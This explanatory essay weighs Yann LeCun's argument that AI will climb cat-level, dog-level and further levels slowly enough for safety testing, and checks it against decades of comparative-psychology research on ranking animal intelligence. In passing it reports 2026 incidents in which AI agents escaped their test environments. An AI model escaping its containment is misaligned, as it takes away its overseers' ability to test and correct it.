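# Will AI pass through animal-like levels in order, and would that leave time for safety testing?

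## What is the ladder argument, and who makes it?

The ladder argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will pass through animal-like levels in order, slowly enough for people to test its safety at each. It is a response to the fear that someone will one day switch on a machine far more capable than any human without having learned anything from a weaker one. The argument's best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. He led AI research at Meta, the owner of Facebook, for 12 years and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs.

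LeCun put the argument most fully in a March 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He expected superintelligence to arrive gradually, whereas he said people who predict catastrophe picture it as an event. The first machines with "all the characteristics of human-level intelligence" would be about as smart as "a cat or a parrot", and their builders would work upward from there. Along the way, they would add guardrails, or built-in limits on what a system may do, and learn how to make them hold. LeCun didn't expect anyone to get the guardrails right at the first attempt. Sometimes a system would do something unexpected and its engineers would correct it, much as engineers refined the turbojet, a comparison he often makes.

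By then he had held the view for at least a year. In a February 2023 post, quoted in Global Advisors' *Quote* (2025), he said that researchers would have to reach "cat-level AI and dog-level AI" before human-level AI. At the Viva Tech conference in Paris that year, Business Insider reported, he said that the field was missing something big even for "dog intelligence". In January 2024 he told TIME that AI would have to go through "simpler forms of intelligence" before reaching human intelligence, and that even those were still very far off.

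The Decoder's *Here's how we get to superhuman AI, according to Meta's Yann LeCun* sets out the most detailed version, a plan in seven phases. Machines first learn how the world works by watching it, as baby animals do. Next they pursue goals within guardrails, then plan and reason, and then plan hierarchically, breaking a large goal such as a trip from New York to Paris into smaller ones. Animal levels appear only in the fifth phase, when engineers scale the systems up from about the level of a mouse or rat to that of a dog or crow, adjusting the guardrails as they go. More varied training follows, and finally people notice that the machines have become smarter than humans in almost all areas.

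LeCun restated the conclusion at a meeting in Seoul in October 2026. He said that AI evolves gradually and in many fields at once, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He still thinks AI has most of the ladder left to climb. At the same meeting, he said that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old does without any training (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He calls the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments preventable, and they have not changed his mind (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

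### Language models, frontier models and benchmarks

Most of the AI systems in the news are language models, and LeCun explained how they work on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Engineers take a very large amount of text, hide some of the words, and tune a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, until it predicts the hidden words well. A network given only the words before the gap learns to predict what comes next. To write, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers usually train the model further so that it answers questions and carries out tasks instead of merely continuing a text.

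A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. Exams written for people can also serve as benchmarks. LeCun often points out that language models pass the bar exam for lawyers, but no machine can learn to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher as a ten-year-old can.

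LeCun thinks they lack a world model, an internal model of the surroundings that a system uses to predict the effects of its actions. From the current state of the world and a possible action, the model estimates the state of the world a moment later, so the system can simulate a sequence of actions before it moves. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun holds that language models will not reach real intelligence at all. The ladder he has in mind is therefore for machines that learn as a child or an animal does.

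### A version without animals

In June 2023 the security technologist Bruce Schneier made a similar argument in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He reasoned that AI and robotics grow out of earlier technologies such as machine learning and automation, whose security risks are already here and increase as the technologies become more powerful and more common. He expected to see any new risks "coming long before they get here". But he had just signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He thought the comparison was fair, although he did not expect extinction.

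Schneier borrowed his sequence from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in September 2017 that machines bent on getting rid of humanity would come only after milder ones: annoying machines, then "really grumpy" ones, then machines less intelligent and less belligerent than the final ones. People would adjust the machines and the world around them along the way. Brooks accepted that there might be difficulties but denied that they would come as a shock.

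The steps in this version are milder cases of the danger itself. A slightly hostile machine is evidence about a very hostile one, provided that the hostility is visible. It is less obvious what people could learn about a machine that can break into a bank from one that navigates like a rat, and LeCun's version has to explain that connection.

### The four premises

LeCun has never laid the argument out in steps. It comes apart into four premises:

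1. Order: AI reaches animal levels in sequence, the lower before the higher.
2. Danger comes late: no dangerous capability arrives before the upper levels. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if misused or uncontrolled, such as breaking into defended computer networks.
3. Spacing: the levels are far enough apart in time for people to test a system at one and correct it before the next arrives.
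4. Carry-over: what people learn about safety at one level holds at the next.

The conclusion is that developers will have found and fixed the serious faults in their safety measures by the time those faults could do great harm. It depends on every premise. If the levels don't come in order, nobody working on a cat-level system knows what to prepare for, since the next system might match a dog or might outdo every living chemist. If danger doesn't come late, trial and correction loses its main advantage, which is that early mistakes do little harm. If the levels come in order, with the dangerous ones last, but only a few weeks apart, test results will describe a system that its makers have already replaced. Even long gaps between levels are of little use unless the lessons from one level apply to the next, because engineers could spend ten years learning to control a cat-level machine and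 find that a dog-level one fails in ways they had never seen.

Someone can find each premise plausible and still have reason to doubt the argument as a whole, because it needs all four. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, and the four were independent, the chance that all of them held would be about 41 percent. This figure is only an illustration, since the premises are probably not independent and most of them can hold in part (some lessons about safety might carry over and others not).

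LeCun mostly asserts that AI will pass through the levels in order, but he has offered an argument that danger will come late. In early 2024 he argued that a language model gives someone trying to make biological weapons no real help beyond what a search engine and a library provide, though he told TIME in the same discussion that future systems "are a different story".

LeCun has said that human-level AI will take "at least a decade and probably much more". That estimate covers the whole path, so the first level could still take a long time and the others follow quickly. In an earlier post, *Human Level AI* (2022), he wrote that researchers do not know how many new concepts they still need, and so cannot predict how long human-level AI will take. If they don't know how many ideas are missing, they also can't know whether those ideas will arrive one by one, which makes it hard to be confident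 about the time between levels.

LeCun offers the most on whether safety lessons from small systems would carry over to larger ones. The systems he wants to build would choose each output by optimising an objective that includes guardrails. One guardrail might be "obey humans", and another might forbid obeying when that would hurt somebody. In a Paris talk in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part, he contrasted such systems, "controllable and safe by design", with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning (extra training after the main training). If the same mechanism governs the small system and the large one, there is some reason to expect lessons from the first to apply to the second. This is not guaranteed, and LeCun says nobody will have a mathematical proof that such a system is safe.

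He also has reasons for calm that are independent of the ladder argument. He thinks the wish to dominate comes from the evolution of social species, and that machines won't have it unless someone builds it in. He also expects well-behaved AI systems to police the bad ones.

### Can there be a ladder if intelligence is not a line?

About two minutes before he mentioned the cat and the parrot, LeCun told Fridman that intelligence is "not a linear thing" that a single number can measure. He said people are smarter than orangutans in some ways, and orangutans are smarter than people in others, such as the skills they need to survive in a forest. IQ tests work approximately for humans, he said, because humans are all built much alike. But he argued that different kinds of mind have different collections of skills, so one cannot say which is more intelligent.

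Taken literally, this claim defeats the ladder argument. If nobody can rank two different minds, then "as smart as a cat" has no clear meaning and there are no higher levels to work toward. LeCun departed from the literal claim a few minutes later, when he described orangutans as almost as smart as people.

On a more charitable reading, "cat-level" refers to a complete architecture at small scale, not a rank among species. Much of what LeCun has said fits this. The machines he described to Fridman would have all the characteristics of human-level intelligence from the start, only less of it. When TIME asked him about the obstacles, he named the parts he would combine (world models learned by observation, planning, perhaps a short-term memory) and said that together they might open a path to "cat-level intelligence". In *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024),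 he praises real cats for nearly the same abilities, saying that they remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason a little. He also seems to use animals only as rough indications of scale, since he says "a cat or a parrot" and "a dog or a crow", and someone with a serious ranking of species in mind probably wouldn't treat a mammal and a bird as interchangeable.

Read this way, the two statements are compatible. Minds can differ along many dimensions while a small version of one design still comes before a large version of it. The top of the ladder also makes sense without a single scale, because "smarter than humans in almost all areas" compares minds with humans area by area.

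This reading weakens the other premises, though. The order now holds only within one family of machines. A system of a different design, such as a language model, could acquire a dangerous capability without first being cat-level in this sense, so the premise that danger comes late would need separate support for every design that people build. Even within the family, we could infer little about what a machine can do from the label "cat-level". A small system with the right parts, trained on chemistry papers instead of a cat's experiences, would have skills that no cat has, as we would expect from LeCun's own account of intelligence as a collection of skills.

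The spacing between levels also changes. Once engineers have a working design at the scale of a cat, the time to the next level depends mainly on how fast they can enlarge it. In 2024 LeCun thought hardware would hold them back, because he estimated that matching the computing power of a human brain would take roughly 100,000 to a million of the processors then in use. The interval between cat and human would then depend on how quickly companies can buy and run chips, not on the biology of cats.

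If "cat-level" means a place in a ranking of species, as most listeners probably assume, the argument depends on such a ranking existing. Whether animals can be ranked this way is separate from whether AI would follow such a ranking.

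## Why did comparative psychologists stop ranking species on one scale?

Comparative psychology, the study of how behaviour and mental abilities differ between species, grew out of Darwin's theory of evolution. If humans and animals share ancestors, their minds should have something in common. According to *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987), early psychologists also believed that living animals still displayed some of the stages through which the human intellect had passed. If so, psychologists could hope to rank animals from least to most intelligent.

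Few comparative psychologists now hope to rank species on one scale of intelligence, but three claims about why are easily confused. The most secure is that animals did not evolve in a single line, so their descent does not put them in order. The second is that nobody has a valid common test, one that measures intelligence fairly in animals with different bodies and senses. Decades of disappointing experiments support this claim. The third and boldest is that non-human vertebrates (animals with backbones) do not differ in intelligence at all. Someone can accept the claim about descent and reject the other two, and each has different consequences for talk of "rat-level" or "cat-level" AI.

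### The ladder of descent

The scala naturae, Latin for "ladder of nature", is the old idea that all living things form one line from lowest to highest. Macphail traces it to Aristotle and says it survived until people accepted Darwinism. Psychologists kept using it for longer, under the name "phylogenetic scale". In 1965, M. E. Bitterman, an American psychologist who ran influential experiments on fish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys, still wrote of what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

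In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that no such scale exists. Evolution produces a branching tree, and every living species is at the tip of a branch. Goldfish and rats descend from a common ancestor that was neither a goldfish nor a rat, and both lines have been evolving ever since. A fish, a rat and a monkey are therefore not successive stages of one lineage, so comparing them does not show how any trait evolved. Dewey, in an online psychology textbook, applies the point to almost the same animals that LeCun names. Listing rat, cat, monkey and human in order wrongly suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat. Cats did not descend from rats, and there is no reason to expect the abilities of separate species to form a smooth progression.

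Hodos and Campbell's paper hurt the reputation of comparative psychology. According to Tolman (1989), doubts about the field grew until Hodos and Campbell declared its evolutionary ambitions misplaced. Two years later, another critic announced the "fall of comparative psychology". Macphail, who defended comparisons between distant species, thought Hodos and Campbell were clearly right about evolutionary descent.

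Bitterman conceded less, arguing that if two living species share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, unless each species evolved it separately. If they differ, at least one lineage must have changed. Bitterman (1975) points out in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* that people infer the anatomy of extinct animals from their living descendants in the same way. This is a good reason to compare a goldfish with a rat, but no reason to place the rat above the goldfish.

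Other psychologists tried to keep the ranking without claiming that the species in it formed a line of descent. They proposed evolutionary grades, which are levels of organisation that separate lineages can reach independently, much as birds and bats both came to fly. In 1984 the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb argued that comparative psychology did have a theory, which was to classify behaviour by grade regardless of how the animals were related. Campbell and Hodos answered in 1991 that evolutionary scientists could not agree on a definition of anagenesis, the progressive change that supposedly moves a lineage from one grade to the next.

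Greenberg (1995) replied to them in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*. He accepted that scientists had disagreed about the details, but said that they now used the word consistently to mean progressive change. He proposed measuring progress by complexity, which one can estimate by counting the kinds of parts in an organism. He also argued that comparisons between distant relatives work in practice, since toxicity tests on rodents can predict how humans will react.

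Greenberg's main example came from T. C. Schneirla, who ranked animals by how flexible their behaviour is. With Ethel Tobach, Schneirla distinguished five levels and placed all the primates in the highest. Greenberg wanted to divide the highest level into three: primates without language, apes that had learned some language, and humans. That would make seven levels for the whole animal kingdom, probably too few to separate a rat from a cat and a cat from a dog. Greenberg also accepted that many orderly arrangements are possible, so someone who wants to use animals as milestones needs a reason to prefer one of them.

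According to Macphail, grades would have a firmer basis if intelligence evolved in every lineage by adding the same devices in the same order, because each device depends on the earlier ones. A fish and a bird could then be at different stages of one sequence even though neither descends from the other. Without a constraint like this, we could still reasonably call one species more intelligent than another if it solved more kinds of problem. But it might have evolved those abilities by a different route, in which case the less able species would not show what an earlier stage looked like.

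The branching tree does not refute the ladder argument on its own, because LeCun's argument depends on an order of ability among animals, not on ancestry. He has never claimed that dogs descend from rats, and AI systems descend from neither. Only experiments can establish whether animals have such an order.

### Fink's maze

In *Mind and Performance* (1954), Harold Fink reported one of the most ambitious attempts to compare species on a single test. Thomas (1986), in *Vertebrate Intelligence*, calls the study "monumental and heroic" before explaining why it failed. Fink built a maze with four alleys and put food at the end of one. Once an animal had made ten runs in a row without a mistake, he moved the food to another alley, continuing in a fixed order until the animal had learned all four. He tested 10 dogs, 10 cats, 10 chickens, 9 pigs, 20 rats, 45 turtles and tortoises, one goat and one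 rabbit this way. Fifty blindfolded college students traced a version of the maze with a finger.

Fink counted the trials each animal needed, the trials on which it made an error, and its total errors. On the average of the three measures, humans ranked first, followed by opossums (from a later study by another researcher), pigs, dogs, eastern painted turtles, the goat, chickens, rats, the rabbit, cats, and finally the other turtles and tortoises. Eastern painted turtles thus ranked above the rabbit and cats, while their own relatives ranked last. Fink tested only one rabbit, a young one, so its rank means very little, but he tested ten cats.

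Fink knew that his tests did not treat the species equally, and he tried to correct for this. He set time limits according to running speed, so turtles had 30 minutes for each trial and dogs had 1.3 minutes. But animals learn best when a reward quickly follows the action that earned it, and a longer limit did not shorten the turtle's delay between choosing an alley and reaching the food. To keep the animals equally hungry, Fink gave them their whole daily ration as rewards during the trials. Thomas points out that this would suit some species better than others, because rats nibble all day, whereas dogs eat most of their food at once. Fink did not try to correct for differences in the senses. His subjects also differed in age, with some very young and some of the turtles relatively old.

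All the species eventually learned the whole sequence, so Fink had found differences only in how quickly they learned it. Thomas concluded that nobody could tell from such data whether those differences came from intelligence or from something else.

### Reversal learning

If counts of trials and errors mislead, a researcher can instead look for a kind of learning that only some species show. Bitterman did this with reversal learning. The experimenter rewards an animal for choosing A over B until it prefers A, then rewards only B until it prefers B, and keeps switching, typically for about 20 reversals. Some animals learn each reversal as though it were a new task. Others need fewer trials each time, which psychologists call progressive improvement.

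Bitterman used two versions. In the spatial version, the correct panel was always the left or the right one until the next reversal. In the visual version, the correct panel had a particular colour or pattern and its position varied at random, so the animal also had to learn that position did not matter. Bitterman's results of 1965, as Thomas presents them, were remarkably tidy:

| Animals | Improved on spatial reversals? | Improved on visual reversals? |
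|---|---|---|
| Mammals (monkeys, rats) | Yes | Yes |
| Birds (pigeons) | Yes | Yes |
| Reptiles (turtles) | Yes | No |
| Fish (mouthbreeders) | No | No |

Further testing did not support the ladder these results suggest, in which reptiles do something that fish do not, and birds and mammals do that and more. By 1975 Bitterman himself reported that fish sometimes improve. He described three groups of goldfish that went through 24 reversals between red and green. One group showed no improvement, the usual result for fish. The other two had to strike a white target before the colours appeared in each trial, and both improved. One of them did especially well, because the experimenters also lit the tank in the correct colour while the fish ate its reward. Thomas reports that both reptiles and fish eventually showed some improvement on both versions, and that the apparent difference between classes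 of animal disappeared.

Bitterman still suspected that fish improve in a different way, since other vertebrates rarely need such help. Pigeons improve partly by forgetting. After many reversals, they begin each new one with little preference left over from the last. Goldfish did not become more forgetful in this way over three reversals. He may have been right, but the table depended on fish not improving at all, so a difference in how they improve would not restore it.

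### Learning sets

An animal has acquired a learning set when it gets faster at solving new problems of a familiar kind. Thomas (2019), in *Learning to learn*, credits the American psychologist Harry Harlow with a major advance on the subject in the late 1940s. In a typical experiment, an animal sees two unfamiliar objects, one of which hides food. The experimenter uses the same pair for a few trials, then brings out a new pair, and continues this way for hundreds of problems.

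The first choice in each problem can only be a guess. An animal that understands the procedure should then choose the same object again if it found food, and switch if it didn't. The best possible score is therefore 50 percent on the first trial and 100 percent on the second. Researchers could compare species by how close they came to 100 percent on the second trial. Bitterman found the habit of ranking animals this way "surprisingly persistent".

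Birds did not fit the expected order. Hunter and Kamil gave four hand-raised blue jays 700 problems each in *Object-discrimination learning set and hypothesis behavior in the northern bluejay (Cynaocitta cristata)* (1971). By the last hundred problems, the jays were right on about 72 percent of second trials. That was about as good as marmosets, which are small monkeys, and better than the final scores of many non-primate mammals, but below what macaque monkeys achieve. An analysis of the jays' choices showed that they increasingly followed the rule of staying with a rewarded object and leaving an unrewarded one.

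Crows belong to the same family as jays, but in the thesis *Learning set performance in the bluejay and the crow*, the crows learned little or nothing of the kind. They made many errors because they preferred certain positions or objects. Placing birds as a group higher on the scale would not account for both results. Four birds of each species are too few to settle how clever crows are, and later researchers have credited crows with impressive numerical skills. But the results do show how misleading it would be to rank species by a single task, or to let one member of a family stand for the rest.

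Rats moved even further. Researchers had readily found learning sets in rats only when the problems used smells, according to Fagan and Olton, in *Spatial Learning Set Acquisition in Rats*. With pairs of odours in place of pairs of objects, rats can be superb. Slotnick, Hanford and Hodos, in *Can Rats Acquire an Olfactory Learning Set?*, trained rats on many such problems until they made almost no errors on new ones. Other rats practised a single problem until they were nearly perfect, but did no better than chance when they first met new odours. Practice with smells alone therefore could not explain the result. The rats had learned something general from the variety of problems. (The third author is the Hodos who had attacked the phylogenetic scale in 1969.)

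This result shows that a rat's rank depends heavily on which sense the experimenter chooses. It does not put rats above monkeys, because the rats used smell and the monkeys used sight, and those scores are not on one scale.

Bitterman explained why testing each species in many ways and keeping its best score also fails. Suppose a score is the product of how well the animal perceives the stimuli and how well it learns. A species with 0.9 for perception and 0.6 for learning scores 0.54. A species with 0.5 for perception and 0.9 for learning scores 0.45, and ranks lower although it is the better learner. Without a separate measure of perception, nobody can work out learning ability from the scores.

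### How a test can hide an ability

A contextual variable is a feature of a test that changes an animal's score without reflecting its ability, such as the sense the test relies on or the reward it offers. Bitterman put forward the idea in 1965. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, show how much these features matter by following one task, matching to sample, through several decades of pigeon research.

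The bird first sees a sample, such as a circle. Two shapes then appear on either side of it, and the bird gets food for pecking the one that matches. A pigeon that does this well may have learned a general rule, "peck whatever is the same as the sample". But it may only have learned separate rules, such as "after a circle, peck the circle", or memorised entire displays. With two shapes there are only four possible displays, so the bird could remember which two call for a peck on the left and which two for a peck on the right.

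To tell these apart, experimenters replace the shapes with something completely different, such as red and green lights. A bird that has learned the general rule should do well almost immediately, while one that hasn't must start again. Chimpanzees pass this test easily, and monkeys also do well. One group of infant chimpanzees needed 816 trials to reach about 85 percent correct, and stayed at that level over their first 24 trials with new stimuli.

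In most early studies, pigeons either failed tests for a concept of sameness or passed them in ways that had a simpler explanation. For example, birds that had learned with red and green did reasonably well with yellow and blue, but pigeons treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green. It would have been reasonable to conclude that primates have a concept of sameness and pigeons do not.

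In 1997 Anthony Wright varied the number of times pigeons had to peck the sample before the other two shapes appeared. Birds that had to peck it once or not at all failed with new stimuli, while those that had to peck it 10 or 20 times succeeded. The 20-peck birds did as well with new stimuli as with old ones. This makes sense because when no peck is necessary, all three shapes appear together and nothing marks the middle one as special. A bird that has pecked one shape 20 times is more likely to treat it as something to match.

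Colombo and two colleagues then required 20 pecks and were surprised when their pigeons failed. They noticed that Wright had trained his birds with three stimuli, while they had used two. With *n* stimuli there are *n* possible samples, *n* − 1 possible wrong answers for each, and two ways of arranging the sides. That makes 2*n*(*n* − 1) displays, or 4 with two stimuli and 12 with three. They reasoned that memorising 12 displays is hard enough to push a pigeon toward learning the general rule. When they trained new birds with three stimuli and 20 pecks, the birds did as well as monkeys in an earlier experiment with a similar format. Like the monkeys, the pigeons coped with a new colour paired with a new shape, but not with two new shapes.

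Monkeys had needed only one response to the sample and two training stimuli, so the species do differ in some ways. But pigeons had the ability they had seemed to lack, and two details of the procedure had hidden it.

Macphail describes a similar case in goldfish. Rats that have been running for a large reward slow down sharply when it shrinks, and become slower than rats that only ever had the small one. Goldfish trained with 40 worms swam just as fast when they were given only four. Bitterman inferred that fish do not form expectations, and so cannot be disappointed. But rats do not always slow down either, for instance when experimenters switch them from strong to weak sugar solution in a runway. Bitterman later showed that goldfish can associate one stimulus with another, an ability he had regarded as the basis of expectations. He gave up his original explanation, but went on to propose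 another difference between the species.

The proper remedy is what Bitterman called systematic variation. If a fish might have failed because it was not hungry enough, the experimenter repeats the test at several levels of hunger, then does the same for every other possible cause of failure. This quickly becomes impractical, because five possible causes at three levels each make 243 combinations. Researchers have rarely tried anything on that scale.

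An AI system would be even harder to test fairly than an animal, because its sensors, its body and whatever serves as its reward differ from a rat's more than a pigeon's differ from a monkey's. If it fails a test that rats pass, it may lack the ability, or its makers may have set up the task in a way that kept the ability from showing. Anyone who treats "below rat level" as a safety finding has to rule out a poor setup first.

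### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail thought that much of the history of comparative psychology consisted of researchers finding abilities in species that earlier researchers had said lacked them. In 1982 he surveyed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any two non-human species. He argued that scientists should therefore adopt the null hypothesis, or default assumption, that all non-human vertebrates are equally intelligent. He attributed humans' greater intelligence to a special capacity for acquiring language.

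He reasoned that one species' success at a task shows nothing about a species that nobody has tested on it. Chimpanzees became famous for moving a box and standing on it to reach a banana, but pigeons also solved a version designed for them. Only failure can show that a species lacks an ability, and only after researchers have ruled out contextual variables as the cause.

At least one result supported the hypothesis. One team had reported that pigeons were worse than rats at finding food in a radial maze, which has several arms leading out from a centre, and attributed this to how each species finds food in the wild. Macphail suspected that the procedure was responsible and advised waiting. Another team then made fairly small changes to the maze and training, and its pigeons did as well as the first team's rats.

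Most of the commentaries published with his 1987 article were hostile. The harshest called the null hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". The neuroscientist Horace Barlow made a more damaging point. Without an agreed definition that allows intelligence to be measured, nobody can say whether species differ in it. The same objection applies to anyone who ranks animals confidently.

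Failing to find a difference between species does not show that they are equal, because small experiments with noisy results often miss real differences. And since there is no complete list of contextual variables, as Macphail admitted, a determined defender of the null hypothesis can explain away almost any failure. The null hypothesis is a good rule for deciding who has to produce evidence, but that does not make it a well-supported description of animals.

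Three decades later, Colombo and Scarf accepted half of it, finding no convincing qualitative differences among the non-human vertebrates they reviewed, mainly apes, monkeys, rats and birds. They called a difference qualitative if one species has a mental mechanism that another lacks, and quantitative if both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently.

Some of their best evidence comes from a task that had seemed to separate monkeys from pigeons. Both can learn to respond to a list of pictures in a fixed order. When experimenters then showed them only two pictures from a five-picture list, monkeys got the order right for every pair, but pigeons were at chance unless the pair included the first or last picture. Pigeons seemed not to know the order of the middle pictures. Colombo and Scarf wondered whether the sudden change of format had confused the birds. They taught four pigeons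 a list of four pictures and mixed 16 trials of the middle pair in with the usual ones, and all four birds did very well on them.

Colombo and Scarf rejected the other half of the hypothesis. Chimpanzees and monkeys learn many tasks more easily than pigeons, need less carefully arranged tests, and apply what they have learned to a wider range of new situations. In Colombo and Scarf's view, species differ in intelligence mainly in how much an experimenter has to adjust the test before the animal succeeds.

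This is plausible, and it makes contextual variables a possible measure of flexibility rather than just a nuisance. But it is less secure than their other conclusion. They concede that speed of learning is a poor guide to ability, and an animal may need less adjustment because people designed the original test for animals like it. Primates also don't always do better. In *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016), the nutcrackers, which are relatives of jays, partly grasped the difference between "same" and "different" after training with just eight pictures. Rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys and pigeons had not done so after training with that many.

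Other specialists are similarly divided. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduced a collection of papers on Macphail's ideas. Nearly all the contributors agreed that there are no qualitative differences, but most thought, unlike him, that there are quantitative ones. The contributors may be unusually sympathetic to Macphail.

The ladder argument depends heavily on whether Macphail or Colombo and Scarf are right. If Macphail is right, rats, cats and dogs are all at one level, and there is only one step below humans. If Colombo and Scarf are right, and their conclusion extends to cats and dogs, there may be several steps, but no ability that cats have and rats lack. To confirm that an AI had reached cat level, developers would then have to measure a difference of degree, which Fink could not do even for cats and turtles.

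## Is there still a general ability on which species differ?

Even if species differ only in degree, as Colombo and Scarf concluded, dogs might do slightly better than rats at everything, or much better at some things and worse at others. Ranking species on a single ladder requires something close to the first case. The best reason to expect that case is a statistical pattern that psychologists first found in people.

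### One factor among individuals, another among species

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Psychologists can summarise much of the variation in scores with a single statistical dimension, which they call the general factor or *g*. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) say in *The evolution of general intelligence* that *g* usually accounts for around 40 percent of the variation among people. Narrower groups of abilities and the peculiarities of individual tests account for the rest. A person's *g* predicts success at school and work better than any specific ability.

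Psychologists disagree about why scores on different tasks rise together. Some property of the whole brain might help with every task, or, in a model that Burkart and colleagues describe, initially separate abilities might strengthen one another as a child grows. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, replied that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and that we can learn nothing from it about how thinking works or evolved. This objection does not rule out ranking species, because a ranking needs only scores that rise together, whatever the cause.

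The scores have to compare species, though, not individuals within a species. The factor *g* compares individuals of one species. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, use a capital *G* for the factor that compares whole species by their typical performance. Either can exist without the other. Suppose chimpanzees with good memories are no better than other chimpanzees at using tools, and the same is true of lemurs, but the average chimpanzee beats the average lemur at both. Then there is a *G* but no *g*. Now suppose that in each species the animals with better memories are also better with tools, but the average lemur has a better memory than the average chimpanzee and is worse with tools. Then each species has a *g*, but there is no *G* on which to rank them.

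Only *G*, the general factor across species, supports a ladder. Studies of general intelligence in mice have found a single factor that accounts for 23 to 44 percent of the variation among individuals, but this doesn't help rank mice against cats. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, listed the uses of *g* and *G* and the ranking of species among their concerns about Burkart's review.

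The evidence for *g* is mixed even within a single primate species. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) found it in a sample of 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. Another team needed more than one factor to describe its chimpanzees' test scores. A correlation between tests can also be misleading because, as Schubiger and colleagues point out, something other than ability, such as how attentive an animal is, may affect its score on every task. The same problem arises between species, since a contextual variable that favours apes on every test would by itself produce a *G*.

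### The evidence for a scale among primates

In 2006 Robert Deaner and his colleagues combined published results for 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species) on tasks ranging from memory to tool use. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) reports that genera that did better in one area usually did better in many others, and that one factor accounted for about 85 percent of the variation. Lemurs and their relatives have the lowest scores on measures of this kind, and great apes have the highest.

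Reader, Hager and Laland, in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), collected reports of what primates had done rather than laboratory test results. The reports covered 62 species and behaviours such as deceiving others, inventing new techniques and learning from companions. One factor accounted for over 65 percent of the variation, and species' scores on it correlated with their scores in Deaner's data. This agreement is the strongest argument for a scale. An apparatus that suits apes could inflate their scores in Deaner's data, but it couldn't explain why they also score higher in Reader's.

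Neither result proves that there is one general ability. Amici and colleagues note that separate abilities could have evolved together because the same conditions, perhaps including life in a large group, favoured them. Species would still form a ranking, as long as those conditions kept occurring together.

More recently, the ManyPrimates collaboration tested short-term memory in 421 animals from 41 species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups, and the animal chose a cup 0, 15 or 30 seconds later. The collaboration compared the scores with 11 features of each species' biology and way of life, including diet, group size and home range, and found that none of them predicted performance.

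van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, went back to the data and tried brain size, which did. The effect was weak across all 41 species, and narrowly missed statistical significance once they corrected for testing more than one measure. But some species had contributed only one or two animals. As van Schaik and his colleagues removed the species with the fewest animals, the fit improved at every step, and it was nearly perfect for the 11 species with at least ten animals each. Among those, each doubling of brain size went with a gain of about eight percentage points, on a test where guessing scores 33 percent. Brain size relative to body size, a traditional measure of animal intelligence, predicted nothing.

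This is what we would expect if small samples had been hiding a real relationship, although 11 species is not many. It is less clear that the larger-brained species had better memories. They did better even when there was no delay, and as the delay grew, their scores fell just as steeply as those of the smaller-brained species. Van Schaik and colleagues suspect that the larger-brained species were paying closer attention. In an earlier, similar experiment, monkeys did much better when the food could be in any of nine boxes than when there were only two, apparently because with two they hadn't bothered to watch carefully. Attention helps with almost any task, so this explanation is compatible with a general ability, but also with the smaller-brained animals having had other things to attend to.

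### Apes, crows and a transparent tube

All of this evidence is about primates. The best-known attempt to include other animals is a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues, who tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. Both required an animal to resist a tempting movement that would not get it the food. Great apes did best, and the size of a species' brain predicted its score better than anything else the team tried. But 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds.

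One of the two was the cylinder task. An animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, so the animal can see the food through the wall. In each of ten trials, the animal fails if it touches the wall before going round to an end.

MacLean's birds included two kinds of jay, but no crows, ravens or jackdaws. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, and set their scores beside MacLean's:

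| Species | Correct trials (%) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100 | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100 | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1 | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97 | 5.2 |
| Coyote | 95 | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4 | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92 | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80 | 89.0 |
| Domestic dog | 79.1 | 87.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3 | 127.1 |
| Western scrub jay | 76.7 | 2.9 |

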